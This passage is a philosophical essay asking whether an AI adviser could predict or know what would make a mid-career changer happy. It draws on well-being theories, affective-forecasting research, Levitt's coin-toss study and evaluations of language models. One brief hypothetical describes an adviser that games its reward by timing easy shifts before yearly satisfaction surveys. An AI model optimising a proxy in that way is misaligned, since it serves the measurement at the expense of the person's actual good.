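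The competent judges for Ana's choice would be people who have worked as both accountants and nurses. An adviser could collect thousands of their verdicts, which Ana could not do. But if the adviser has never felt anything, it isn't a competent judge and can only pass on their verdicts. The judges are also an unusual group, since hardly anyone leaves accounting for nursing without already expecting to prefer it.

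Critics have long doubted that Mill was still a hedonist. If Shakespeare is better because the pleasure of reading him is nobler, then nobility seems to be a good in addition to pleasantness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says one could hold that nobility makes a pleasure more pleasant and that only pleasantness has value, but asks why Mill did not simply count nobility as good.

Other philosophers deny that well-being depends only on experience. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes the division that Derek Parfit made standard in 1984, into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. On a *desire theory*, Ana's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This explains what is wrong with the experience machine. If she wants to look after sick people, lying in a tank does not fulfil that desire, whatever she believes.

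The trouble is that people want things they know little about. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery and can stay there as a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He prefers to stay because he has no idea what life outside is like, but he might well be better off leaving. Ana is in a similar position because she has never worked on a ward.

*Informed-desire theories* therefore count only what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. A closely related view, *ideal adviser theory*, counts what Ana's fully informed self would want for Ana as she is now. An AI adviser could be very good at supplying facts. But on the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of informed desire, Ana must also actually have the desire. If she would want to be a nurse after studying the facts but doesn't want it now, making her a nurse today fulfils no desire of hers.

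Informed people can also want strange things. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who is not neurotic, understands all her options, and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. A desire theorist has to say that counting grass is the best life for her. Some accept this. Others agree with Aristotle that we want things because we think they are good, and that wanting them doesn't make them good.

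*Objective list theories* list the things that make a life good. A list might include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, and some philosophers add autonomy because they think living one's own life reflectively is itself good for a person. By such a list, Ana might do better as a nurse with a satisfaction score of 5 than as an accountant with a 6 if nursing brought her closer friendships and work she was proud of. But the theories don't specify how to weigh a point of satisfaction against a friendship, so the makers of an adviser that gave her a single overall score would have to invent the weights.

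People arrive at such lists by reflecting on what seems valuable, so having a lot of data on accountants and nurses gives an adviser no obvious advantage. The theory can also seem elitist, because it allows that knowledge is good for someone who neither enjoys nor wants it. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid view, on which the items benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them. On that view, the adviser would have to know Ana's tastes as well as the right list.

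Believing in objective goods does not commit anyone to imposing them on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that one can combine a highly elitist theory of well-being with a strict ban on paternalism, and that on some readings Mill came close to doing so.

### Reasoning well as the human good

Aristotle supported his view of the good life with what philosophers call the *function argument*:

1. What is good for a being depends on its characteristic activity, as a good flute player is one who plays the flute well.
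2. The characteristic activity of human beings is the exercise of reason.
3. So the human good lies in exercising reason well, which for Aristotle means in accordance with the virtues.

Aristotle thought reason included governing one's feelings and choosing well in practical matters, as well as solving problems. Ana would exercise it in being patient with a frightened person in her care, or in deciding how much risk to take with her savings.

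The argument seems to confuse being a good human with having what is good for a human. Ana might agree that a brave and generous person is a good human, but doubt that bravery is good for that person. Aristotle's portraits of virtuous and vicious people still give his conclusion some independent support, because many readers would rather have the virtuous lives.

Step 2 is also open to attack. Bernard Williams objected that humans are equally distinctive in making fire and in killing things for fun, and nobody thinks the good life consists of either. If a machine could reason as well as we do, reasoning would no longer be distinctive of humans, yet it would be bizarre if that invention made thinking carefully less good for Ana than it was before.

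Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) avoids this problem by asking which properties are essential to humans, whether or not other beings share them. Perfectionism here is the view that a good life develops human nature to a high degree. Hurka distinguishes physical, theoretical and practical perfection. He measures theoretical perfection by the quality of people's knowledge and practical perfection by the quality of the aims they achieve, and gives more weight to beliefs and aims that are broad in scope and organise many others. Ana could score well on this measure by learning a demanding profession at 45, even if she is often unhappy.

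It is less clear that perfectionism is a theory of what is good *for* Ana. Hurka has defended G. E. Moore's complaint that "good for" adds nothing to "good". If he is right, a perfectionist can call Ana's life as a nurse a better human life, but should not promise that it will benefit her. That would make perfectionism a questionable basis for personal advice unless the person shares the ideal.

### Dignity and people who cannot reason

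Kant's claims about reason concern moral standing, not well-being. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished things with a price, which something of equal value can replace, from things with dignity, which nothing can replace. He held that rational beings have dignity because they can set their own ends and act on moral principles they recognise as their own, so others must never treat them merely as means.

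Kant did not think the purpose of reason is to make us happy, and suggested that instinct would have done that better. He also thought nobody could work out with certainty what would make them truly happy, because that would take omniscience. A very capable adviser might come closer to knowing this than any human has, but its predictions about Ana's satisfaction would not change her dignity.

The most serious objection to this account concerns people who cannot reason in the way it requires. Newborns don't set ends or follow principles, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. If standing depends on the capacity to reason, they seem to have no standing, which almost nobody believes. Perfectionism about well-being faces a similar objection, since it seems to imply that a woman with a severe disability who spends her days happily among people who love her has a poor life.

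Some defenders of Kant reply that babies have the potential to reason. This reply does not cover people who will never be able to reason, and the potential to develop an ability does not usually give someone the rights that come with having it. A medical student, for example, may not operate on patients just because she will probably become a surgeon.

Another reply is that humans are by nature reasoning creatures, which gives every human the same standing, even those who cannot reason because of illness or injury. Critics such as Singer and Jeff McMahan object that this credits individuals with a capacity that only other members of their species have. If one chimpanzee learned to reason as we do, we would surely treat it according to its own abilities, not those of the average chimpanzee.

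Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that human relationships matter to moral standing and that each of us is some mother's child. This view fits how families think about standing better than any test of ability does. But it is harder to explain on this view why strangers owe the same respect to someone who has outlived everyone who cared about them.

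The most promising reply is to give up the claim that reason is the only source of moral standing. Christine Korsgaard, herself a Kantian, argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that animals are also ends in themselves, because things can be good or bad for them. On a view like this, being able to feel is enough for standing, and the capacity to reason adds particular claims, such as the right to refuse an operation. Babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities then have standing whether or not they can reason. But so do many animals, and someone who thinks that a baby matters more than a pig needs another reason, which could be the baby's potential or relationships after all.

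A perfectionist about well-being could make a similar concession by adding pleasure and affection to the list of goods. Another option is to hold that different theories of well-being apply to different people, as some philosophers already do for adults and children.

### Would a better reasoner be worth more than Ana?

Suppose an AI system came to reason better than any human about everything, including ethics. There is a simple argument that it would be worth more than Ana:

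1. A being's worth comes from its capacity to reason.
2. The greater this capacity, the greater the being's worth.
3. A machine could have more of it than Ana.
4. So a machine could be worth more than Ana.

Step 2 is a problem even when no machines are involved. It implies that if Ana's brother reasons better than she does, he is worth more than she is, and a hospital with one bed should give it to him. Most people who believe in human dignity reject this. They can do so by giving the *threshold reply*, which is that standing depends on having enough of the capacity to reason, and everyone who has enough has the same standing.

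Rawls explained the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by comparing people to points inside a circle. Some are nearer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. He called being inside the circle a *range property*. Voting is similar, since a professor of politics and a citizen who turned 18 yesterday each have one vote.

Richard Arneson and others have asked why a small difference in ability should matter so much at the threshold if huge differences above it don't matter at all. The threshold makes more sense if the capacity matters because it lets a person run her life by her own judgement and answer to others for how she treats them. It would be arbitrary if standing were a reward for intelligence. Someone who needs a month to decide about her career has a life of her own to run just as much as someone who needs a minute. The threshold's position may still be vague, and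 people near it would need protection on some other ground, such as sentience.

A machine that passed the threshold would have the same standing as Ana, and this would not lower hers. The reply leaves open a second, higher threshold that such a machine might pass and no human could. But greater intelligence alone would not establish one. Anyone proposing one would have to say what further capacity it requires and why that capacity should matter more than being able to run one's own life. Allen Buchanan, who has written on human enhancement, doubts that we can make sense of a status higher than that of a person.

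Basing worth on feeling has the same problem. If a machine could feel pleasures a thousand times as intense as Ana's, then by Bentham's arithmetic most resources should go to the machine. Nozick made the same objection to utilitarianism with an imaginary creature he called the *utility monster*. Someone who bases worth on feeling can also use the threshold reply, but only by giving up the idea that what we owe each being depends only on how much pleasure it would get.

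None of this affects whether Ana should take a machine's advice, because an adviser doesn't need standing to give good advice, and having it isn't enough. Her GPS gives good directions without any standing, and her three-year-old nephew, who has the same standing as she does, would give her bad career advice.

### What an adviser would have to know

A perfectionist has reason to object if Ana lets an adviser reason for her, but the loss might be small. An adviser that saved Ana three months of worrying about pensions could leave her more time to think about her patients, and a perfectionist should welcome that.

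The table shows what each theory implies for an adviser. Kant's view is in the last row, although it concerns Ana's standing rather than her well-being.

| Theory | What there is to know about Ana's good | Who is best placed to know it | What no adviser could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How pleasant or painful each life would be | Ana, for a feeling she is having now; the most accurate forecaster, for later ones | Only the feelings themselves |
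| Mill's higher pleasures | Which pleasures each life offers and how they rank | People who have experienced both kinds | Ana's own acquaintance with pleasures she has not tried |
| Informed desire | What she would want if she knew the facts, and whether she would get it | Ana, for what she wants now; a well-informed adviser, for the facts | The desire, which has to be hers |
| Objective list | Which things are good for people, and how much of each she would have | Whoever reflects best on values, for the list; a good forecaster, for the amounts | Her friendships and achievements and, on hybrid views, her enjoyment of them |
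| Perfectionism | How far each life would develop her abilities, above all her reason | Someone who understands human nature and knows what Ana can do | The exercise of her own reason |
| Kant on dignity | Nothing a forecast could change, since her dignity is the same in either career | Anyone who recognises her as a rational being | Her own choice of ends |

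## Could a machine predict what will make you happy better than you can?

Suppose hedonism is true, so that the machine can advise Ana well if it knows how pleasant each career would feel to her. Sidgwick's point that she has the last word on a feeling while she is having it still holds if the machine can read her pulse, because researchers can only learn what a pulse indicates by asking people how they feel. But she doesn't have the last word on how she will feel in the future, and psychologists have compared many forecasts like hers with what people later reported.

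### How well people forecast their own feelings

Psychologists call people's predictions of their own feelings *affective forecasts*. Much of the research comes from Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who distinguish four things people predict about a feeling: whether it will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how intense it will be and how long it will last. People are very good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad, according to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, a review of the research. They often overestimate how strongly and for how long it will affect them, an error called the *impact bias*.

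In a typical experiment, people predict how happy they will be in general some time after an event, then report how happy they are when that time comes. Gilbert, Wilson and their colleagues found large errors in forecasts about break-ups, tenure decisions and elections. One cause is *focalism*, the tendency to concentrate on the event and forget everything else that will be going on. College football fans overestimated how much a game would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about it. The error shrank, but did not vanish, when they first considered what else would be on their minds. People also fail to anticipate how quickly they will get used to things.

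Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that part of the error comes from how researchers word the question. Someone asked to imagine an election defeat and predict how happy she will feel "in general" may instead predict how she will feel about the defeat. Researchers don't mention the election when they later ask about her general happiness, so her prediction and her later report may be about different feelings.

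Levine and colleagues tested this on 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the election, half the students predicted how happy they would feel in general if each man won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. In the days after the election, half of each group reported their general happiness and the other half reported their happiness about the result. Students accurately predicted their feelings about the result. They overestimated only when they made a general forecast and then gave a general report. In further studies, most participants misread the general question in the way the researchers suspected, and clarifying it reduced the error.

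Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, reply that the accompanying meta-analysis by Levine's group left out studies that contradict its claim and miscoded others. For seven studies in which people reported their feelings about an event right after it, Levine's group put the average overestimate at −0.01 standard deviations, which is effectively zero, while Wilson and Gilbert put it at 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

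Part of the dispute is about what counts as "right after". In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues had 94 people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predict how bad they would feel after reading all of it. They predicted an average of 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Among other people who read the whole article, those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, those who first answered two questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The gap between 4.92 and 4.33 was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but with only about 90 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest overestimate.

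A hedonist doesn't need to settle much of this dispute. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their feelings in general, and Bentham's sum counts general feelings, including those Ana has when she isn't thinking about her career. Levine's group cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their moods before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months later, their everyday moods were no different from before, although they felt intensely anxious, sad and angry when asked about the attacks. But a job, unlike a news event, demands attention for eight hours a day, so Ana's forecast of how she will feel about nursing covers more of her life than a voter's forecast about an election.

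Research on real decisions gives a more favourable picture of people's forecasts. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, medical students predicted how they would feel about their residency programmes, and those who predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes several months later. People in that research predicted the intensity of a feeling better than its frequency or duration. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the usual conclusion too simple, since some studies find overestimates, some underestimates and some accurate forecasts. So Ana probably knows that she would enjoy talking with patients, but she is more likely to misjudge how much those conversations would improve her mood for the rest of the week.

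### Asking someone who has been there

If people's forecasts go wrong because they imagine the wrong things, they might do better not to imagine anything. Gilbert and three colleagues, including Wilson, tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). Women at a university each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight male students. Before the date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it, using either the man's profile and photo or how another woman had rated her date with him. She then saw the other information, so that everyone went into the date knowing the same things.

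The women who had relied on a stranger's rating made errors about half as large, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, but 75% of the women thought the profile would have given them the better forecast. The study was small. The magazine reports 33 participants and the paper's abstract reports 25. These figures are consistent if eight women, one for each man, dated first and supplied the ratings.

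In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story and predicted how they would feel if an assessor used it to label them as one of three personality types. Some read full descriptions of the types. The rest knew only how another student had felt on receiving the least flattering label. Everyone then received that label, and the students who knew only the other student's reaction made prediction errors 63% smaller than those who had read the descriptions.

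This is encouraging for an AI adviser, which could draw on thousands of such reports. But neither experiment tested anything like Ana's two years of nursing her father. The women with a profile had a few facts about a man they had never met, whereas Ana knows much about what caring for a sick person does to her. The students were also much alike, and strangers' reports are less useful when people differ more.

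How much less is easy to calculate. In the invented figures used earlier, people with Ana's profile rate their satisfaction as nurses with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If Ana takes the rating of one such nurse, picked at random, as her forecast, her standard error is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1, because the nurse may be unusual and so may Ana. With the average of *n* nurses it is:

√(1.5² + 1.5²/n)

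The standard error is about 1.6 with ten nurses and 1.5 with a thousand. Ana's own forecast had an assumed standard error of 2, so one nurse would be a slightly worse guide than Ana, and ten would be a better one. Nearly all the gain comes from the first ten, and Ana could phone that many this week. A machine with a million records can do noticeably better only if it can tell which nurses she resembles.

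### Levitt's coin tosses

Speed dates last five minutes, and few researchers can run experiments on longer-term choices such as careers. The economist Steven Levitt found a way to do so, described in *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016). He used a website where visitors chose a decision they were struggling with, such as "Should I quit my job?", and then saw a random heads or tails. Heads usually meant making the change. Surveys two and six months later asked what they had done and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10.

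The site collected 22,511 usable coin tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job. After two months, 63% of respondents had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected if it had made no difference. For decisions that outsiders had rated as important, such as leaving a job or a partner, the figure was 56%.

People who made an important change were about a point happier than people who didn't, but they might have been heading for happier lives anyway. The coin removes this problem, because chance alone decided who got heads. Levitt divides the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in how many of them changed:

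effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Suppose a coin landing heads raises the share of people who make a change by 12 percentage points, and the heads group is 0.24 points happier on average. If the coin affects happiness only through the decision, changing must have made the people it swayed 0.24/0.12 = 2 points happier. Levitt's actual estimate for important decisions at six months is about one standard deviation of reported happiness, which is very large. The estimate for quitting a job is also large and statistically significant. At two months, the estimate for important decisions could not be distinguished from zero. The journal version, Levitt (2021), also reports that people assigned by the coin toss to make an important change were more satisfied with their decisions.

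Levitt himself points out most of the weaknesses in these results. The participants were largely young, educated men who followed his popular work, and only 8,159 surveys came back at six months. Friends' reports suggest that people who had obeyed the coin were more likely to answer the two-month survey (86% against 80%). The calculation also fails if the coin affects people's moods other than by changing their decisions, for instance by making someone who ignored "quit" feel like a coward.

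If the estimate is roughly right, people who are undecided about a big change tend to be too cautious. This need not be a forecasting error, since someone may hesitate to leave a marriage because of the children even though she knows leaving would make her happier. But Levitt's result does affect how Ana should read a forecast based on everyone who changed career in middle age. It concerns people who were close to undecided, and they may fare differently from those who were pushed out of their jobs or had planned to leave for years. An adviser that pools all of them could compare her with the wrong people.

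### What machines have achieved

Before language models, the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, was the best-known test of whether machines can predict how lives turn out. In it, 160 research teams received thousands of facts about each of several thousand American families and tried to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades. The best machine-learning models did only slightly better than simple ones with four predictors.

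In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models facts about people from a sample of 64,000 in 64 countries, including income, health and how free they felt, and asked the models to predict each person's life satisfaction. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B were off by 1.57 points on average and Gemma 3 27B by 1.80. Ordinary regression, a much older statistical method, was off by 1.37, though it had the advantage of being fitted to answers from the same survey.

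If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 1.57 corresponds to a standard error of about 2.0, the same as the invented figure for Ana's own forecast. The models also had an easier task than her adviser would. They estimated people's current satisfaction from facts about their present lives, without having to predict what those facts would be in three years.

The models' forecasts were least accurate for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the people a wrong forecast could harm most. The models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, and overestimated the harm done by unemployment and poor health. They also understated the differences between countries, even though they had information on where each person lived.

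All four models are old by the standards of late 2026. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) ran six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 93,901 people in September 2026. Among people with similar incomes, the predictions were between 24% and 60% less spread out than the real answers. Even a good forecaster would produce some of this narrowing. If a forecaster has no other faults and can explain a share R² of the variation between people, the spread of its predictions will be √R² times the real one. A forecaster that can explain a quarter of the variation should therefore give predictions half as spread out as the real answers. Regression narrowed the spread in Powdthavee's data too. A narrow spread doesn't prove that a model is wrong, but a model that predicts a 6 or 7 for nearly everyone is of little use to somebody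 who wants to know whether she would be one of the miserable nurses.

Powdthavee also did something close to what Ana's adviser would have to do. He took 2,000 people's profiles, changed only their income position, and asked Claude to predict each person's satisfaction at every position from 1 to 10. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.154 points per step. Ana's adviser could similarly swap "accountant" for "nurse" in her profile. But a survey taken at one moment records who is satisfied, which may not match what would happen to a given person who changed. Unhappy people may earn less partly because they are unhappy. Only something like Levitt's coin, or a lottery for nursing places, could check such predictions.

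*Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports a much higher accuracy of around 93.5% for language models. That figure means little without knowing how many of the people were satisfied. If nine in ten were, a program that always answered "satisfied" would score 90%. The paper also reports an ROC score of around 88.5%, usually read as how often a model ranks a satisfied person above a dissatisfied one. Guessing would score 50%, so this is stronger evidence, but sorting people into two groups is far less precise than telling Ana whether to expect a 5 or a 7.

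Neither Pataranutaporn and colleagues nor Powdthavee compared machines with people's own forecasts, because their participants reported how satisfied they were but made no predictions. A proper test would ask people who are about to change career for their forecasts and give a machine the same facts. A year later, researchers would compare both sets of forecasts with the ratings those people gave. They would also test two simpler methods, a regression and the average rating of earlier career changers. A machine might well win, given how much less accurate people's own forecasts were than a single stranger's report. It is less clear that a general chatbot would beat the average.

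### Does an adviser need feelings to predict them?

Ana might object that her adviser has never felt tired or proud. If machines feel nothing, everything they have learned about pleasure comes from what people say about it. She could compare the adviser to someone born blind who has read every book on colour.

A machine's lack of feelings seems to matter less for forecasting than one might expect. A blind shopkeeper with good sales records can predict which colour of paint will sell. The regression equation that beat all four language models has no feelings. The speed daters had felt attraction and boredom many times, yet they predicted their enjoyment more accurately from a stranger's rating than from their own imagination.

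Some apparent failures of empathy come from a lack of information. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), human coders compared the emotion words people had used in personal posts with the words language models supplied instead. In 57 cases, the coders decided the post contained too little information to show which word fitted better. A human reader could not have done much better from the same text.

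The objection is stronger where there are few reports to learn from. Pataranutaporn's group gave models made-up research linking absurd things to life satisfaction, from hearing unicorn voices to having a dinosaur companion. They then asked about phrases in between that the models had not seen. Three of the four models shifted their predictions smoothly with the wording, as if similar phrases must describe similar experiences. A person facing something new can also imagine what it would be like, and sometimes try a little of it. Ana could spend a week shadowing a nurse on night shifts. Her reactions would be new evidence, which she could share with the adviser.

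### Which feeling should the adviser predict?

So far "how Ana will feel" has covered how she feels from moment to moment, how she later remembers a period, and how satisfied she says she is with her life when asked. One of these can rise while another falls. Levitt asked people how happy they currently were, while the surveys behind the language-model studies asked how satisfied people were with their lives, "all things considered".

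The best-known evidence that experience and memory diverge comes from a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. Patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and rated the whole procedure afterwards. The later ratings depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure took.

Suppose one patient's pain runs 2, 5, 8 and then stops, while another's runs 2, 5, 8, 4, 1. The second patient feels all the pain the first does and then some more, for a total of 20 rather than 15. But if patients remember pain as the average of its worst and last moments, the first remembers an 8 and the second a 4.5. An adviser that minimises felt pain would therefore choose the shorter procedure, while one that minimises remembered pain would choose the longer.

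These patients may remember correctly how long the procedure took. Levine and colleagues cite work by Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein suggesting that people neglect duration partly because they think the question is about the average moment. This makes an adviser's job harder, since the people whose ratings it learns from may have answered a different question from the one its makers had in mind.

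The makers of an AI career adviser face the same choice on a larger scale. If they reward it for the satisfaction scores that users give each December, it could raise Ana's score by getting her easy shifts in November, whatever the rest of her year was like. If they reward it for momentary feelings, it might steer her away from hard things she would later be glad to have done. With more data, the makers would learn how closely these measures track one another, and perhaps how to raise each, but not which one to raise.

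A strict hedonist would measure happiness by adding up how good or bad each moment feels, counting memories only for the pleasure or pain of having them. The evidence on machines doesn't fit this measure well, because language models have mostly been predicting life satisfaction, which a hedonist cares about only as a rough sign of how people feel hour by hour. To train an adviser on this measure, its makers would need people to report their feelings many times a day for years, before and after changing career. If Ana told such an adviser that she would accept a worse year for the sake of one she would be glad to look back on, a strict hedonist would have to say that she was making a mistake.

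## Could a machine know what you would want if you were fully informed?

Many philosophers think that if Ana would rather have a hard year she is proud of than a pleasant one, her preference should decide which is better for her, as long as it does not rest on a mistake. They then have to say what she would prefer if she were not mistaken. According to *ideal adviser theory*, what is good for Ana is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want for her as she is. An AI adviser that could work this out would know what is good for her without first choosing a measure of happiness.

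### From ideal observer to ideal adviser

The theory resembles an older one about morality. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) uses this observer as a model for a machine that gives moral advice, and lists its six features. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no stake in the matter, is free of passion, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth gave it all the facts because picking out the morally relevant ones would have assumed an answer to what morality is. Critics objected that no such being exists and that the list ignores the role of emotions in moral judgement.

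Firth's observer reacts in the same way whoever is asking, so it is not much help to someone wondering whether nursing would suit her. Ideal adviser theory replaces it with an improved version of the person herself. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, illustrates this with Lonnie, who feels wretched on a trip abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear fluids would soon help. Railton finds what is good for Lonnie in three steps:

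1. Start with Lonnie as he is, including his tastes and circumstances.
2. Give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of his body, mind, history and surroundings. Call the result Lonnie-Plus.
3. Ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place.

Lonnie-Plus knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids, but he also knows what the milk would do, so he would want to want the fluids.

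The third step is to ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie, because what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself could be quite different. crazy88, co-author of a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know them.

On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wish. The same facts explain the wish. So an adviser doesn't have to construct a perfect Lonnie. A pharmacist who knew the signs of dehydration could give the right advice.

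### Why the theory seems made for a machine

Ana's sister knows her well but has never worked on a ward, and the careers counsellor who knows about wards met Ana only last week. A machine with ten years of Ana's messages and the records of thousands of nurses might combine knowledge of Ana with knowledge of the work.

A comment on crazy88's post describes how the machine could combine them. The machine builds a model that predicts Ana's decisions. It then separates what she ultimately values from what she believes, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, the original model predicts that he will drink it, and the corrected model predicts that he will ask for water. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for superintelligent machines, applies the same idea to humanity as a whole.

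The separation is easy in the bleach example, but it is hard when someone is choosing a career. Suppose Ana wants to be a nurse because she believes nurses spend most of their shifts with patients, and the machine replaces this belief with the true figure of, say, a third. Whether she would still want the job depends on what she valued about it. If she valued the conversations with patients, she might lose interest, but if she mainly wanted to be useful, she might not mind the paperwork. Her past decisions may fit both motives, because she has never had to choose between them. The comment warns that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy and that getting coherent advice out of it would not be trivial.

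There are also many ways to improve a person's point of view. *On the limits of idealized values* mentions giving her all the relevant facts, having her imagine them vividly, and letting representatives of different perspectives argue until they reach a conclusion. These methods could produce different answers for Ana, and the machine couldn't determine which method to use from facts about nursing.

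David Enoch asks why someone who thinks that desires make things good should care about improved desires at all. We fix a watch because there is a correct time for it to match. If the watch's reading *made* it noon, there would be no reason to fix it. Enoch concludes that informed desires matter only if they help us find out about a good that doesn't depend on them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with the example of tasting ice cream. People who want to know which flavour they like best clean their palate between tastes so that they react to the real flavour, even though there is no right answer apart from what they like. Similarly, learning about night shifts makes Ana's preference a preference about nursing as it is. This seems a good reply, but it requires her to know what nursing is like, and critics doubt that information can always teach her that.

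### Can one person know every life?

Sobel had himself attacked the theory on this ground in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). His argument, as crazy88 reconstructs it, has two premises. You can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. If Ana-Plus works as a nurse for thirty years and then tries accounting, she will experience it as a former nurse.

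The most plausible remedy Sobel can find is for Ana-Plus to live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it, and the person who remembers all the lives will have a point of view that none of the people who lived them shared. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane, or that she might come to think the real Ana so limited that she would be better off dead. He also points out that Ana's outlook changes over time, so she has many informed selves (one for each year, for example) who may give conflicting advice.

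Rosati (1995), who gave ideal adviser theories their name, goes further and argues that the adviser could not have a coherent personality. In a review, Norlin (1995) illustrates the argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating each life takes a different kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this raises hard problems for the theory but does not show that such an adviser is impossible.

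According to *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate, Loeb (1995) raises the more practical worries that learning enough could take several lifetimes and that the adviser's verdict might change with each new piece of information. Limiting the adviser to the science of Ana's day would stop the verdict from changing, but it would also make what is good for Ana depend on the century she lives in.

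Defenders have several replies:

- **Ask for less information.** Norlin suggests that an adviser who knew everything *Ana* is capable of knowing might satisfy even Rosati. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* similarly argues that versions requiring informed preferences are more plausible than their critics maintain.
- **Judge lives without living them.** Anton Tupa, in a 2006 thesis, argues that knowing facts about a life can be enough to assess it, and doubts that knowing what it feels like adds anything evaluative.
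- **Use several advisers.** crazy88's post suggests simulating versions of a person who have developed in different ways, and letting them vote and bargain. None of them would need amnesia. But none would know every life either, and someone would have to decide which versions get a vote.
- **Accept mistakes.** Stephen Campbell, also in a 2006 thesis, compares lives in pairs and expects a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, which is all people get when they rank flavours of ice cream.

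Whether these replies work depends on what the theory is for. If it is meant to define Ana's good, it has to give a correct answer in every case, and a vote among simulated Anas looks arbitrary. But a method for finding out what is good for her only has to do better than the alternatives. For that, Ana needs an adviser who can compare her current life with one other, not with all possible lives. Sobel's objections are much weaker against this kind of adviser than against the theory that inspired it.

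### Why should Ana listen to her informed self?

Rosati's other objection would apply even if Ana-Plus were possible. Norlin illustrates it with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self needs empathy that she lacks to understand how much this hurts them, and may then want her to stop for their sake. But without that empathy, she may not be moved by this wish, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

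Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines that your fully informed self converts to a religion. The information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. Your informed self now wants you to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for you to do so just because you heard this. Shemmer concludes that a recommendation counts as advice only if someone you have good reason to trust could, in principle, see the justification for it.

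He also asks why the informed self should want what is good for you. John may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but that shows what is good for John, not for his neighbour. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting someone's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Zhuang (2025) similarly argues that Railton's account either struggles to explain why the informed self's wishes should matter to you or is circular.

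A defender can answer the chocolate example by pointing out that people care about more than their present tastes. Beaulieu argues in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her. Ana may be impatient with sick strangers but wish she weren't. Ana-Plus's advice to become more patient would then serve something Ana cares about now. If Ana had no such wish, she would have much less reason to follow the advice, however well informed it was.

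The circularity is less of a problem for a machine's makers than for a philosopher, because the makers could instruct the machine to give weight to Ana's own concerns and not to those she would acquire with superhuman knowledge. But they would then be relying on their own view of how to treat her, not on her informed wishes.

### When an experience changes the judge

Suppose the machine knows everything about nursing and about Ana as she is today. L. A. Paul argues that Ana could still be unable to choose in the usual way. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul asks you to imagine that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say that it is wonderful, but that you have to become one to understand why.

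Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also changes what they care about most. Her main real-life example is having a child, and she thinks emigrating or taking a new job can also qualify. People usually make such decisions by imagining the life ahead and asking whether they would like it. Paul argues that they can't do this for a transformative experience, because they don't know what that life will be like or what they will care about once they are living it.

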